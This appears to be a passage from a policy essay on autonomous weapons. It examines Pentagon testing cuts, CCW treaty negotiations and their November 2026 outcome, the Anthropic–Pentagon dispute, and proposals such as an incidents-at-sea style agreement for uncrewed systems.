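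In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate. It sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute, and it aims to put new commercial AI models into service within 30 days of their public release. Although the strategy covers office software as well as weapons, it is the most direct evidence that competition affects decisions about safety, because the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, justified it as a race. He had made a similar argument about small drones in July 2025, when he wrote that "Our major risk is risk-avoidance", according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin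 drone surge*.

The evidence that oversight of testing has weakened is firmer. In May 2025 Hegseth cut back the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee the realistic testing of new weapons. He argued in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that some of the office's work was redundant and hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the cuts reduced its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office had partly recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, and that it oversaw 173 weapons programmes in 2025, down from 265 the year before. Part of that drop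 came from programmes the Pentagon had cancelled or merged.

The remaining staff told the auditors that they now handled more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. One of these fields was electronic warfare, which includes the jamming and false signals that can mislead an autonomous weapon. Senator Warren (2026) published a letter from members of the armed services committees who want the cuts reversed and complain that the office's annual public reports have disappeared from its website. They also cite the auditors' finding that, in February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route.

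These cuts affect all kinds of weapons, and nobody has publicly traced an accident to them. The faults that contributed to the Gettysburg shooting down an American jet predate the cuts, so the office did not prevent them even when it was larger. It is also unclear how much competition explains the reorganisation, since Hegseth cited efficiency as well as speed.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the same auditors questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps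 toward applying the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are also too few to represent the whole group.

Faster approval need not mean weaker testing. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, notes that approvals for weapons that shoot down drones have long been slow. Under that guidance, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. The department says the memo authorises no compromise of safety (St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). Dropping a duplicate review does no harm if conditions are the same. But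 a detector that works well in one place can fail in another, so the safeguard depends on who decides whether a change is "material".

Nearly all of this evidence is American, partly because US auditors publish their findings. Comparable figures for Chinese or Russian weapons testing do not appear to exist, so it is unclear whether the American cuts are unusual.

### Trusting a weapon more than it deserves

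The Pentagon also intends to learn from using autonomous systems. In an October 2026 letter on a programme to speed up their adoption, Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems grow, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Field trials can reveal problems that a laboratory misses, such as a confusing display or a radio that fails in the rain, but they are much worse at revealing rare errors.

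If a drone mistakes one friendly vehicle in 1,000 for an enemy, it has about a 26% chance of making at least one such mistake in an exercise where it observes 300 friendly vehicles. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. For 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. If they don't run those trials, the drone will first encounter that many friendly vehicles in war.

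Leaders decide how often to use a weapon according to how reliable they believe it is, but the harm depends on how reliable it really is. In the earlier example, commanders fly 40% more operations because they think the new weapon halves the harm from each one. If they are right, total harm falls to 70% of what it was. If poor testing has misled them and the weapon is no better than the old one, total harm rises to 140%. Weak testing can therefore add to both risks at once, since it leaves faults in the weapon and gives leaders unwarranted confidence to use it. The calculation assumes that leaders use a weapon more when they believe it is more reliable. The Patriot case and the surveys support this assumption, but nobody has measured the effect for autonomous weapons.

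### Which measures lower both risks?

Better target recognition is the clearest example of a measure that may lower accident risk while raising structural risk. It reduces mistaken attacks, which also makes a weapon more attractive to a government considering an attack. Data support the reduction in mistakes, at least for detectors under test conditions, but the claim that governments would use such weapons more often is mostly inference.

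A rule that a person must approve each attack can lower both risks. The person may catch a mistake, and the need for trained people limits how many attacks a government can run at once and how fast an exchange of fire can grow. Some evidence for the second effect comes from officials who told Schulman that crew shortages forced them to ration drones. The first effect is less dependable because people can miss mistakes, as the Tornado shootdown showed. The rule also leaves the attacker's soldiers as safe as before, so it does not remove the political temptation to use force that remotely piloted drones already create. And a government that adopts the rule alone gives up speed, which Work expected to be the focus of competition.

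Limits on how long a weapon may search, and over how large an area, reduce its opportunities to err. If mistakes were proportional to both, halving the two limits would cut mistakes to a quarter. Such limits also make a weapon less useful for a deep attack on another country, but they barely affect a gun that guards a harbour, which needs little range beyond it. An army could get around a limit on each weapon by launching four times as many, which would restore the original number of mistakes. To prevent this, the limits would have to cover the whole operation. These conclusions rest on how the weapons work, because no public record compares mistakes with and without such limits.

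| Measure | Mistaken attacks | Readiness to use force | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better target recognition | Fewer per operation | Probably greater | Detector tests; inference about use |
| A person approves each attack | Fewer, given time and separate information | Somewhat lower | Shootdown inquiries; interviews |
| Limits on duration and area | Fewer | Lower for attacks far from home | Inference |
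| Fuller testing before use | Fewer | Lower if tests expose faults, greater if they reassure | Arithmetic; auditors' warnings |
| Soldiers alongside the machines | Possibly more | Lower | Inference |

The last row comes from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who want governments to keep a significant human presence on the battlefield so that an aggressor still loses soldiers. This could increase accident risk, because autonomous weapons would have many more friendly people and vehicles around them to misidentify.

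## Which of the two risks do current rules and negotiations address?

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Their draft texts cover in some detail weapons that strike the wrong target and commanders who use them unlawfully, but no provision addresses the risk that governments will become more willing to go to war because the weapons work. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons doesn't address that risk either, and neither, for the most part, do the voluntary declarations on military AI.

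### A treaty that any member can block

The CCW is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons. According to A News, the existing protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. No protocol deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and many governments want one that would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. If each state independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, there would be only a 28% chance that all 128 accepted it. Agreement is more likely in practice because governments bargain and few like to be the only one objecting, but they reach it by moving the text towards what the least willing state will accept.

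The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) does the detailed work. In 2023, members gave it a mandate to write the elements of a possible instrument "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention", without prejudging whether that instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025). Under its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, the group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus in September 2026. By then 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were voting members of the convention, about 55% of all voting members and well short of consensus.

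### What the November 2026 conference decided

The members review the convention every five years, and the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument before the conference. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week.

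The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Its president told reporters that members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to develop the instrument and can also recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

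Anews quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as calling this a "significant achievement" and saying that a binding instrument was still possible. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate does not rule out a treaty, but the members kept the consensus rule, so the governments that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

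The ICRC reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier, in a resolution of the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The General Assembly can pass such a resolution by majority vote, but it isn't binding, whereas the CCW can produce binding law only if no member present objects.

The objecting governments differ. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The American delegate praised the September report but said that the group needed more time, probably several years with more sessions in each, and suggested that states voluntarily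 exchange information about their practice. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. China committed itself to very little when it supported developing rules within the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept.

LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine is fighting for its survival and uses drones that steer themselves to the target at the end of their flight, so an interest in these weapons does not always lead a government to oppose rules on them.

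### The draft text, provision by provision

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 shows what the experts were considering before the last round of negotiations. The table sorts the text's key provisions by the harm each would mainly prevent. "Failure" means accident risk.

| Provision | Chiefly guards against | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully | Unlawful use, failure | "Prohibited" |
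| No use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires | Failure | "Prohibited" |
| No attacks on civilians or civilian objects | Unlawful use | "Prohibited" |
| No making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Unlawful use | "Shall refrain" |
| Limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Failure | "Should" |
| No significant change to the mission by the software without a person | Failure | "Should" |
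| A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or self-destruction | Failure | "Should" |
| Legal reviews, testing, training, steps against automation bias | Failure, unlawful use | "Should" |
| Accountable individuals and internal investigation of incidents | Unlawful use | "Must" |

The strongest wording mostly covers things that humanitarian law already forbids. Nearly all the engineering measures, which would reduce accident risk the most, are recommendations. The exception is the ban on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Under that rule, a commander using a weapon like the Harpy, which searches for radars for more than two and a half hours, would have to know enough about it to say what it might find in that time. If the area contained a civilian airport with a radar, and the commander could not rule out a strike on it, the attack would be unlawful.

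The prohibitions would have done little in the case of the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, because the jet's crew were not civilians. The recommendations on testing, training and automation bias fit the case much better, since the battery's crew had learned to trust the software and had trained mainly against ballistic missiles. The provision on investigations might not have applied, because it covers incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law. It also asks for internal mechanisms, so even if it had applied, it would not have obliged an armed force to publish anything.

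The limit on the number of engagements is probably the most useful recommendation, because it restricts how many mistakes a shared flaw can cause. In the earlier example of fifty drones that have lost contact with their operators, a limit of two attacks each would cut the possible mistaken strikes from 400 to 100. The limit would also slow an exchange of fire between two fleets, although the draft's stated reason for it is the need to anticipate and control the weapons' effects.

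The table has no row for structural risk. A government could invade its neighbour without breaching the text if it tested its weapons thoroughly, trained its crews, limited every drone to a defined area and twenty minutes of searching, kept a working off switch, and attacked only military targets. Some provisions would make the invasion slower or more expensive.

### What the text lost in September

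The version that the group adopted in September is weaker on accident risk than the draft. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes, and that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The final text also omits the draft's references to design, development and ethical considerations. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

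ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the requirement of adequate predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. A few weeks later, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations did not regard the two terms as agreed in humanitarian law or as having a shared meaning. He tried to save the paragraph by clarifying it. He had already dropped another paragraph, on manufacture and transfer, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

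The chair's list of what the group kept includes the definition, human control and judgment, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's lifetime, responsibility, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. That last requirement is still relevant to accidents, since nobody can understand the likely effects of a weapon that behaves erratically. But France said more work was needed on matters including the technical side of testing, the review of modified weapons, and limits on changes that a system makes to its own mission. Türkiye also said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control.

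Human Rights Watch points out that the scope of the text narrowed from all international law to humanitarian law alone. This matters for structural risk because humanitarian law does not include the UN Charter's ban on the use of force between states. The broader wording would have done little to restrain a government bent on war, since the Charter already binds it, but it would have given delegations a reason to discuss the decision to fight.

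The ICRC's own proposals would go further than either version. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would reliably spare civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target while the soldiers are on board, but it then goes back to carrying civilians, and a weapon with buses in its target profile would not detect the change. Both proposals would prevent many mistaken and unlawful attacks, but an invading fleet that destroyed only tanks, radars and warships would comply with them.

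### The Pentagon's own rules

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its stated purpose is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which is nearly the definition of accident risk. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing must be realistic and account for an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request input from the operator.

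Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development starts and again before they enter service. Weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt, although this kind of weapon has the best-documented accidents. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although people often describe it as requiring a human in the loop, and it bans no category of weapon. It goes further than the September text on reliability, though, so the American position in Geneva seems to reflect unwillingness to make testing an obligation to other governments more than indifference to testing. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, as its head of research has suggested, without asking any other government.

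The directive does not require officials to consider whether a weapon would make a president more willing to attack. An American official could reply that this question is for the president and Congress, not for the office that approves weapons. That is a fair division of labour, but it works only if someone outside that office considers the question. Schulman's interviews with advisers suggest that officials examined single drone strikes more carefully than the choice to begin a campaign.

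### Voluntary declarations

In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers all military uses of AI, not only weapons, and is not legally binding. The endorsing states agree that they should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train people to avoid automation bias, test systems throughout their lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures are similar to those in the directive and likewise mainly address failure and unlawful use.

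The first version of the declaration, from February 2023, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 version dropped that clause. The clause was the closest the declaration came to addressing structural risk, because it concerned how a crisis between nuclear powers might escalate out of control.

A separate series of summits, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), has taken place in The Hague, Seoul and, in February 2026, the Spanish city of A Coruña. About 60 states endorsed the Seoul document in 2024, which included human control over nuclear decisions. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the summit's 20 principles, and the United States and China did not. The principles were familiar ones, such as human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans,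 said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" between restricting themselves and falling behind their rivals. This is the same dilemma as in the invented example of two governments choosing whether to test or to hurry, and here it arose over principles that nobody could enforce.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic tried to set a limit that the directive does not. It had supplied its AI model Claude to the Pentagon under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose and threatened to drop the company. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a statement on the company's website.

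Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might be critical to national defence. But he said today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American soldiers and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable. He also argued that without proper oversight fully autonomous weapons could not exercise the judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist.

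This is an argument about accident risk, by the test of whether the harm would remain if the weapon worked perfectly. A sufficiently reliable model, with suitable oversight, would answer the objection, so it weakens as models improve. The company will have to keep deciding whether it still applies. Amodei's essay a month earlier, *The Adolescence of Technology*, raised a different worry, that a fleet of armed drones could let a very small number of people seize or keep power because it needs no soldiers who might refuse orders. That is mostly a fear of misuse. Neither text puts much emphasis on the idea that reliable weapons might lead democracies into more wars.

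The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon moved to label the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The government argued chiefly that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. At about the same time, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. How much that excludes depends largely on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon writes itself and which gives it a lot of discretion.

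### Why the rules concern conduct and reliability

The simplest explanation is the treaty's scope. The CCW's full title refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". A drone that hits only enemy tanks fits neither description, even if it makes an invasion more tempting. Humanitarian law also applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. This protects civilians and prisoners, because an army cannot excuse its conduct by claiming a just cause, but it also means that the experts at the negotiations are used to leaving the decision to fight out of the discussion. The ICRC, which has shaped the debate more than most governments, stays neutral on who is right to go to war.

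The mandate does not fully explain the lack of discussion of structural risk, however. The convention's preamble recalls the duty of states not to threaten or use force against one another and expresses a wish to help end the arms race. Delegations that wanted to discuss structural risk could have cited both. They would still have needed consensus, and a government that objects to the word "reliability" would surely object to a clause on whether its weapons make force more tempting.

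Verification is another part of the answer, because it is easier to investigate a mistaken attack than to show that a war was avoidable. But outsiders cannot easily check reliability either. If a treaty limited every drone to one hour of searching, the limit would be a number in the software. An inspector could not see it by looking at the airframe, and the owner could change it overnight with an update. In a September statement, Türkiye ruled out reading the text as a duty to share source code or training data. If verification were the whole explanation, the drafters would have left out most of the engineering provisions too. The difficulty of verification may instead help to explain why those provisions were recommendations.

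States' interests probably matter more. Every armed force wants weapons that hit what it aims at, and each also gains when its rivals' weapons are reliable. Pakistan, for example, would have been safer in 2022 if India had not accidentally launched a missile into its territory. But states buy autonomous weapons to fight with fewer losses. In the bargaining model of war, a state that would suffer less in a war can extract concessions without fighting one. A strong state that promised to forgo this advantage would give up something valuable. A state facing invasion by a larger army would also object, since machines can make up for the soldiers it lacks.

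This account does not explain why the word "reliability" disappeared from the September text if reliability is a shared interest. The most likely reason is that a government can test its own weapons without promising anyone that it will. It would gain from a treaty through its rivals' promises, but it may see almost no value in promises it cannot check, and its own promise might bring lawsuits, delay, or criticism after every accident. Two positions fit this explanation. Reuters reported that Washington wants flexibility on human judgment, and ThePrint, repeating Reuters, says Russia and the United States have long argued that existing law is enough. In the same article, the chair gave the other side's answer, that existing law places duties on states and individuals and not on machines. Critics think this leaves gaps when nobody chose the particular target.

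### Where the threshold for war does come up

The General Assembly has raised structural risks several times. Its First Committee approved its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons in 2023, by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. That resolution expressed concern about an arms race and about "lowering the threshold for conflict", according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The resolution of December 2025 added concerns about escalation and miscalculation, and the Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

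In both cases the concern appears in the introductory clauses, which explain why the Assembly is acting but make no requests. The UN General Assembly resolution of 2025 also mentions international peace and security in the paragraphs that make requests, but these send the matter back to the CCW, to be dealt with "in the context of the objectives and purpose" of that convention. The concern about war therefore goes to a body that has treated the decision to go to war as outside its work.

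Campaigners also raise structural risk, but less prominently than they used to. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by thousands of AI researchers, that warned mainly of an arms race but also that replacing soldiers with machines would make it easier to go to battle. Stop Killer Robots lists a lower threshold for war among the problems on its website. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots joined just before the Review Conference, lists the risks as unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the loss of accountability. This may be good tactics, because delegates in a humanitarian forum have to answer an argument about civilians but can dismiss one about future wars as speculation.

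The closest thing to a rule about structural risk concerns nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of the command systems for nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. This guards against losing control of a crisis, which could happen even if the software worked as designed. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine states that voted against have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

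## What could reduce the risk from weapons that work as designed?

Because the Geneva texts leave out structural risk, most proposals for reducing it come from researchers, and one of the best precedents comes from Cold War navies. Few measures both make governments less ready to attack and make crises easier to control. Raising the expected losses from an invasion does not make a standoff between two drone fleets easier to control, and a hotline does not make a government less willing to attack a weak neighbour.

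### Keeping soldiers beside the machines

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that autonomous weapons should fight only where the army using them also has a meaningful human presence, in mixed teams or in separate units on the same battlefield. Manufacturers would not design machines to fight without people from their own side nearby, and governments would not deploy formations made up only of machines. An attacker would still lose soldiers, which gives its leaders a reason to hesitate.

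In the bargaining game described earlier, the chance of war rose from 25% to 44% when the attacker's cost of war fell from 0.20 to 0.05. If this rule raised that cost to 0.15, the chance would be about 31%. If the rule also exempted countries defending their own territory, and so cut the defender's maximum cost from 0.40 to 0.30, the chance would be 25%. The proposal contains no such exemption, but this result is a reason to add one.

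No army appears to have adopted such a rule to restrain its own government. Armed forces do combine people and machines, but for military reasons. For example, the American XQ-58A Valkyrie is a drone meant to fly as a "loyal wingman" beside crewed fighters, but with a range of about 3,000 miles, it could also fly without them.

The enemy, reporters and anyone studying satellite images could often tell whether soldiers were present. They would find it harder to judge whether that presence was "meaningful", since a government could station a few engineers far behind the front and claim to comply.

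The obvious objection is that the rule deliberately keeps soldiers at risk. A defence minister would have to tell parents that their daughter was in the vehicle because an empty one would have made the war too easy to start. Governments already use soldiers as a tripwire, but they do that to deter an enemy, not to restrain themselves. Supporters can reasonably reply that soldiers as a group may be safer if their governments start fewer wars, though some would still die because of the rule. The rule would also mainly restrain governments that mind losing soldiers, and voters in those countries may be the least willing to accept it.

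States may have a selfish reason to keep crewed forces. The 2020 RAND wargame suggested that they may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. But it also suggested that replacing them may not look like a weaker commitment, and one exploratory game cannot show which effect is stronger.

### Public reports and parliamentary votes

Fewer soldiers on a battlefield means fewer witnesses, so the public may hardly notice a war and leaders may overrate their weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would require detailed public reports on what autonomous weapons can do, where governments deploy them and what happens when they do. They would also give journalists and independent watchdogs access, including to command centres. This would make using force politically harder without putting more soldiers in danger.

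The United States has tried something similar for air strikes. In 2016 President Obama ordered the government to publish yearly figures on strikes outside active war zones and the civilians they killed. The first release counted 64 to 116 civilian deaths in 473 strikes. Outside groups could check these figures against their own estimates, which were several times as high. President Trump revoked the order in 2019, which would have been harder if Congress had written the requirement into law.

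Reports help only if voters object to what they read. The surveys suggest that Americans care more about civilian deaths than about which weapon caused them, so a report that listed deployments but not civilian deaths would probably change little. Armed forces will argue that reports help the enemy, but delaying publication by some months would address much of that concern.

Requiring legislative approval would stop one leader from starting or continuing a war alone. Existing laws often depend on whether soldiers are in danger, which allowed American administrations to argue that low-risk strikes were not "hostilities". Germany's 2005 law requires parliament's consent when German soldiers take part in armed operations abroad, so it arguably doesn't cover a mission carried out only by machines. It would be better to base the requirement on the force used, for example by requiring approval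 for any strike on another country's territory.

Legislative votes can stop attacks that put few soldiers at risk. In 2013 the British House of Commons rejected military action against Syria by 285 votes to 272, and the prime minister, David Cameron, dropped the plan. Two years later a British remotely piloted drone killed a British member of Islamic State in Syria before Parliament had approved strikes there, and the government justified it as self-defence. A law requiring legislative approval would need an exception for self-defence, and governments will stretch it. The law would also restrain only countries whose legislatures have real power over war.

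### Limits on numbers, places and targets

A cap on the number of autonomous weapons would make a large invasion harder to mount and limit how far an exchange of fire between machines could grow. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, and inspectors counted them. The treaty lasted until relations between Russia and the West collapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

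Small drones are much harder to count. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Thomas Shugart sorts the features of uncrewed systems by whether a rival could verify them. A rival can often see a drone's position, movements and lights, and sometimes its weapons. It cannot easily tell how many drones are in an area, whether a person is controlling them, or what they will do if attacked. Since piloted and autonomous drones differ mostly in software, a cap on autonomous weapons alone would be nearly impossible to check. A cap on all armed drones above a certain size would be easier to check, but it would miss the small ones.

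Limits on where autonomous weapons can operate are more practical because outsiders can see where a drone is. China and India agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border. When their soldiers clashed there in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. People still died, and both sides have since broken the agreements, but Shugart thinks the restrictions may have prevented further deaths.

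Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss similar off-limits areas for autonomous systems in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They see the main difficulty as political, because the riskiest places are those that rival governments claim, and staying out can look like giving up the claim. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 avoided this problem by leaving every territorial claim as it was. But nobody was close to fighting over Antarctica, so the same wording might not be enough in the South China Sea.

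The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people could also reduce structural risk. An invader that wants to hold a town has to fight people in its streets and buildings. If it could not use autonomous weapons for this, it would need more soldiers. The effect would be smaller if remotely piloted drones could do the same job, since the ban would still permit them.

The closest precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It has about 160 members, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced they would leave because they feared Russia. They wanted mines to make up for a shortage of soldiers, and a country facing invasion would want autonomous weapons for the same reason. Compliance would also be hard to check in advance, and even video of a drone diving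 at a soldier would not show whether a person had chosen him as the target.

### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The measure with the longest record is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to keep naval captains from mistaking harassment for the start of a war. In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews had harassed one another with close passes, deliberate bumping and mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several passes near the carrier USS Essex, and everyone on the bomber died.

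*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) sets out the terms of the U.S.-Soviet agreement. Ships must stay well clear of each other, must not simulate attacks or shine lights on another ship's bridge, and must not obstruct a carrier that is launching aircraft. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side gives warning of dangerous activities, and the navies meet every year to discuss violations. Moscow wanted fixed minimum distances, but the US Navy refused and was still refusing decades later, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article.

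Within two years, the number of incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo. Relations were also improving in those years, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop. Better evidence comes from the 1973 Middle East war, when relations were bad and nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them.

In April 1980, soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing a Soviet exercise. Some American officials wanted to postpone the annual review. A Pentagon legal adviser replied that the review was the right place to raise violations, and the delegation went to Moscow, according to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022).

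Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, describes a harder test in 1983. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, its navy interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled telling the Soviets that "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and they stopped.

Dangerous behaviour continued under the agreement. Soviet warships bumped American ships in the Black Sea in 1988, and Russian jets flew very low past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in 2016. The navies were still holding reviews in May 2021 (U.S. Navy, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*, 2021). The agreement was never meant to prevent an invasion, and it did nothing to prevent the invasion of Ukraine nine months later.

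It worked partly because crews could see violations for themselves and because the navies discussed them in private. An American diplomat recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and would be punished, according to another U.S. Naval Institute article. The Soviet navy also valued a relationship with the US Navy that no other Soviet service had. Today each side is likely to post video of an incident before discussing it privately, which makes such an admission much harder.

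### Agreed behaviour for uncrewed systems

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model. A human captain can understand an instruction to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but a machine keeps following its program even when the program no longer fits the situation. A rival may then read an intention into a manoeuvre that nobody ordered. Agreed rules would make the machines' behaviour more predictable, and rivals could check compliance by watching the machines, without seeing their code.

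Machines may suit such an agreement better than crews do in some respects. A captain can judge what distance is safe, but a program has to be given a number, so the fixed distances that the US Navy rejected in 1972 might be sensible for drones. A software update could also correct a fault across a whole fleet, while a navy has to discipline pilots one at a time.

Some of the proposed rules would not need a treaty. A government could declare that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back if attacked. If every government did this and kept its word, nobody would have a reason to shoot first. But a ship whose sensors falsely detected an incoming shot would still open fire, and rivals cannot check beforehand that the software follows the rule.

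Horowitz and Scharre also warn that governments abandon rules that make a weapon useless. The old law on capturing merchant ships required attackers to protect the crews. Submarines could not do this in the First World War without surfacing and becoming easy targets, so the law broke down. Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that a military harms itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for instance, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

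Governments could also mark uncrewed systems with paint, lights or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. There seems little reason to believe the marks, since an owner might gain by lying. Even honest marks could mislead, because many systems switch between modes and their own operators have sometimes misunderstood them. Shugart suggests a more useful signal, which would show that the owner has lost control of a drone. This could stop a rival from treating a stray drone as an attack, although a government probing its rival's defences could fake the signal.

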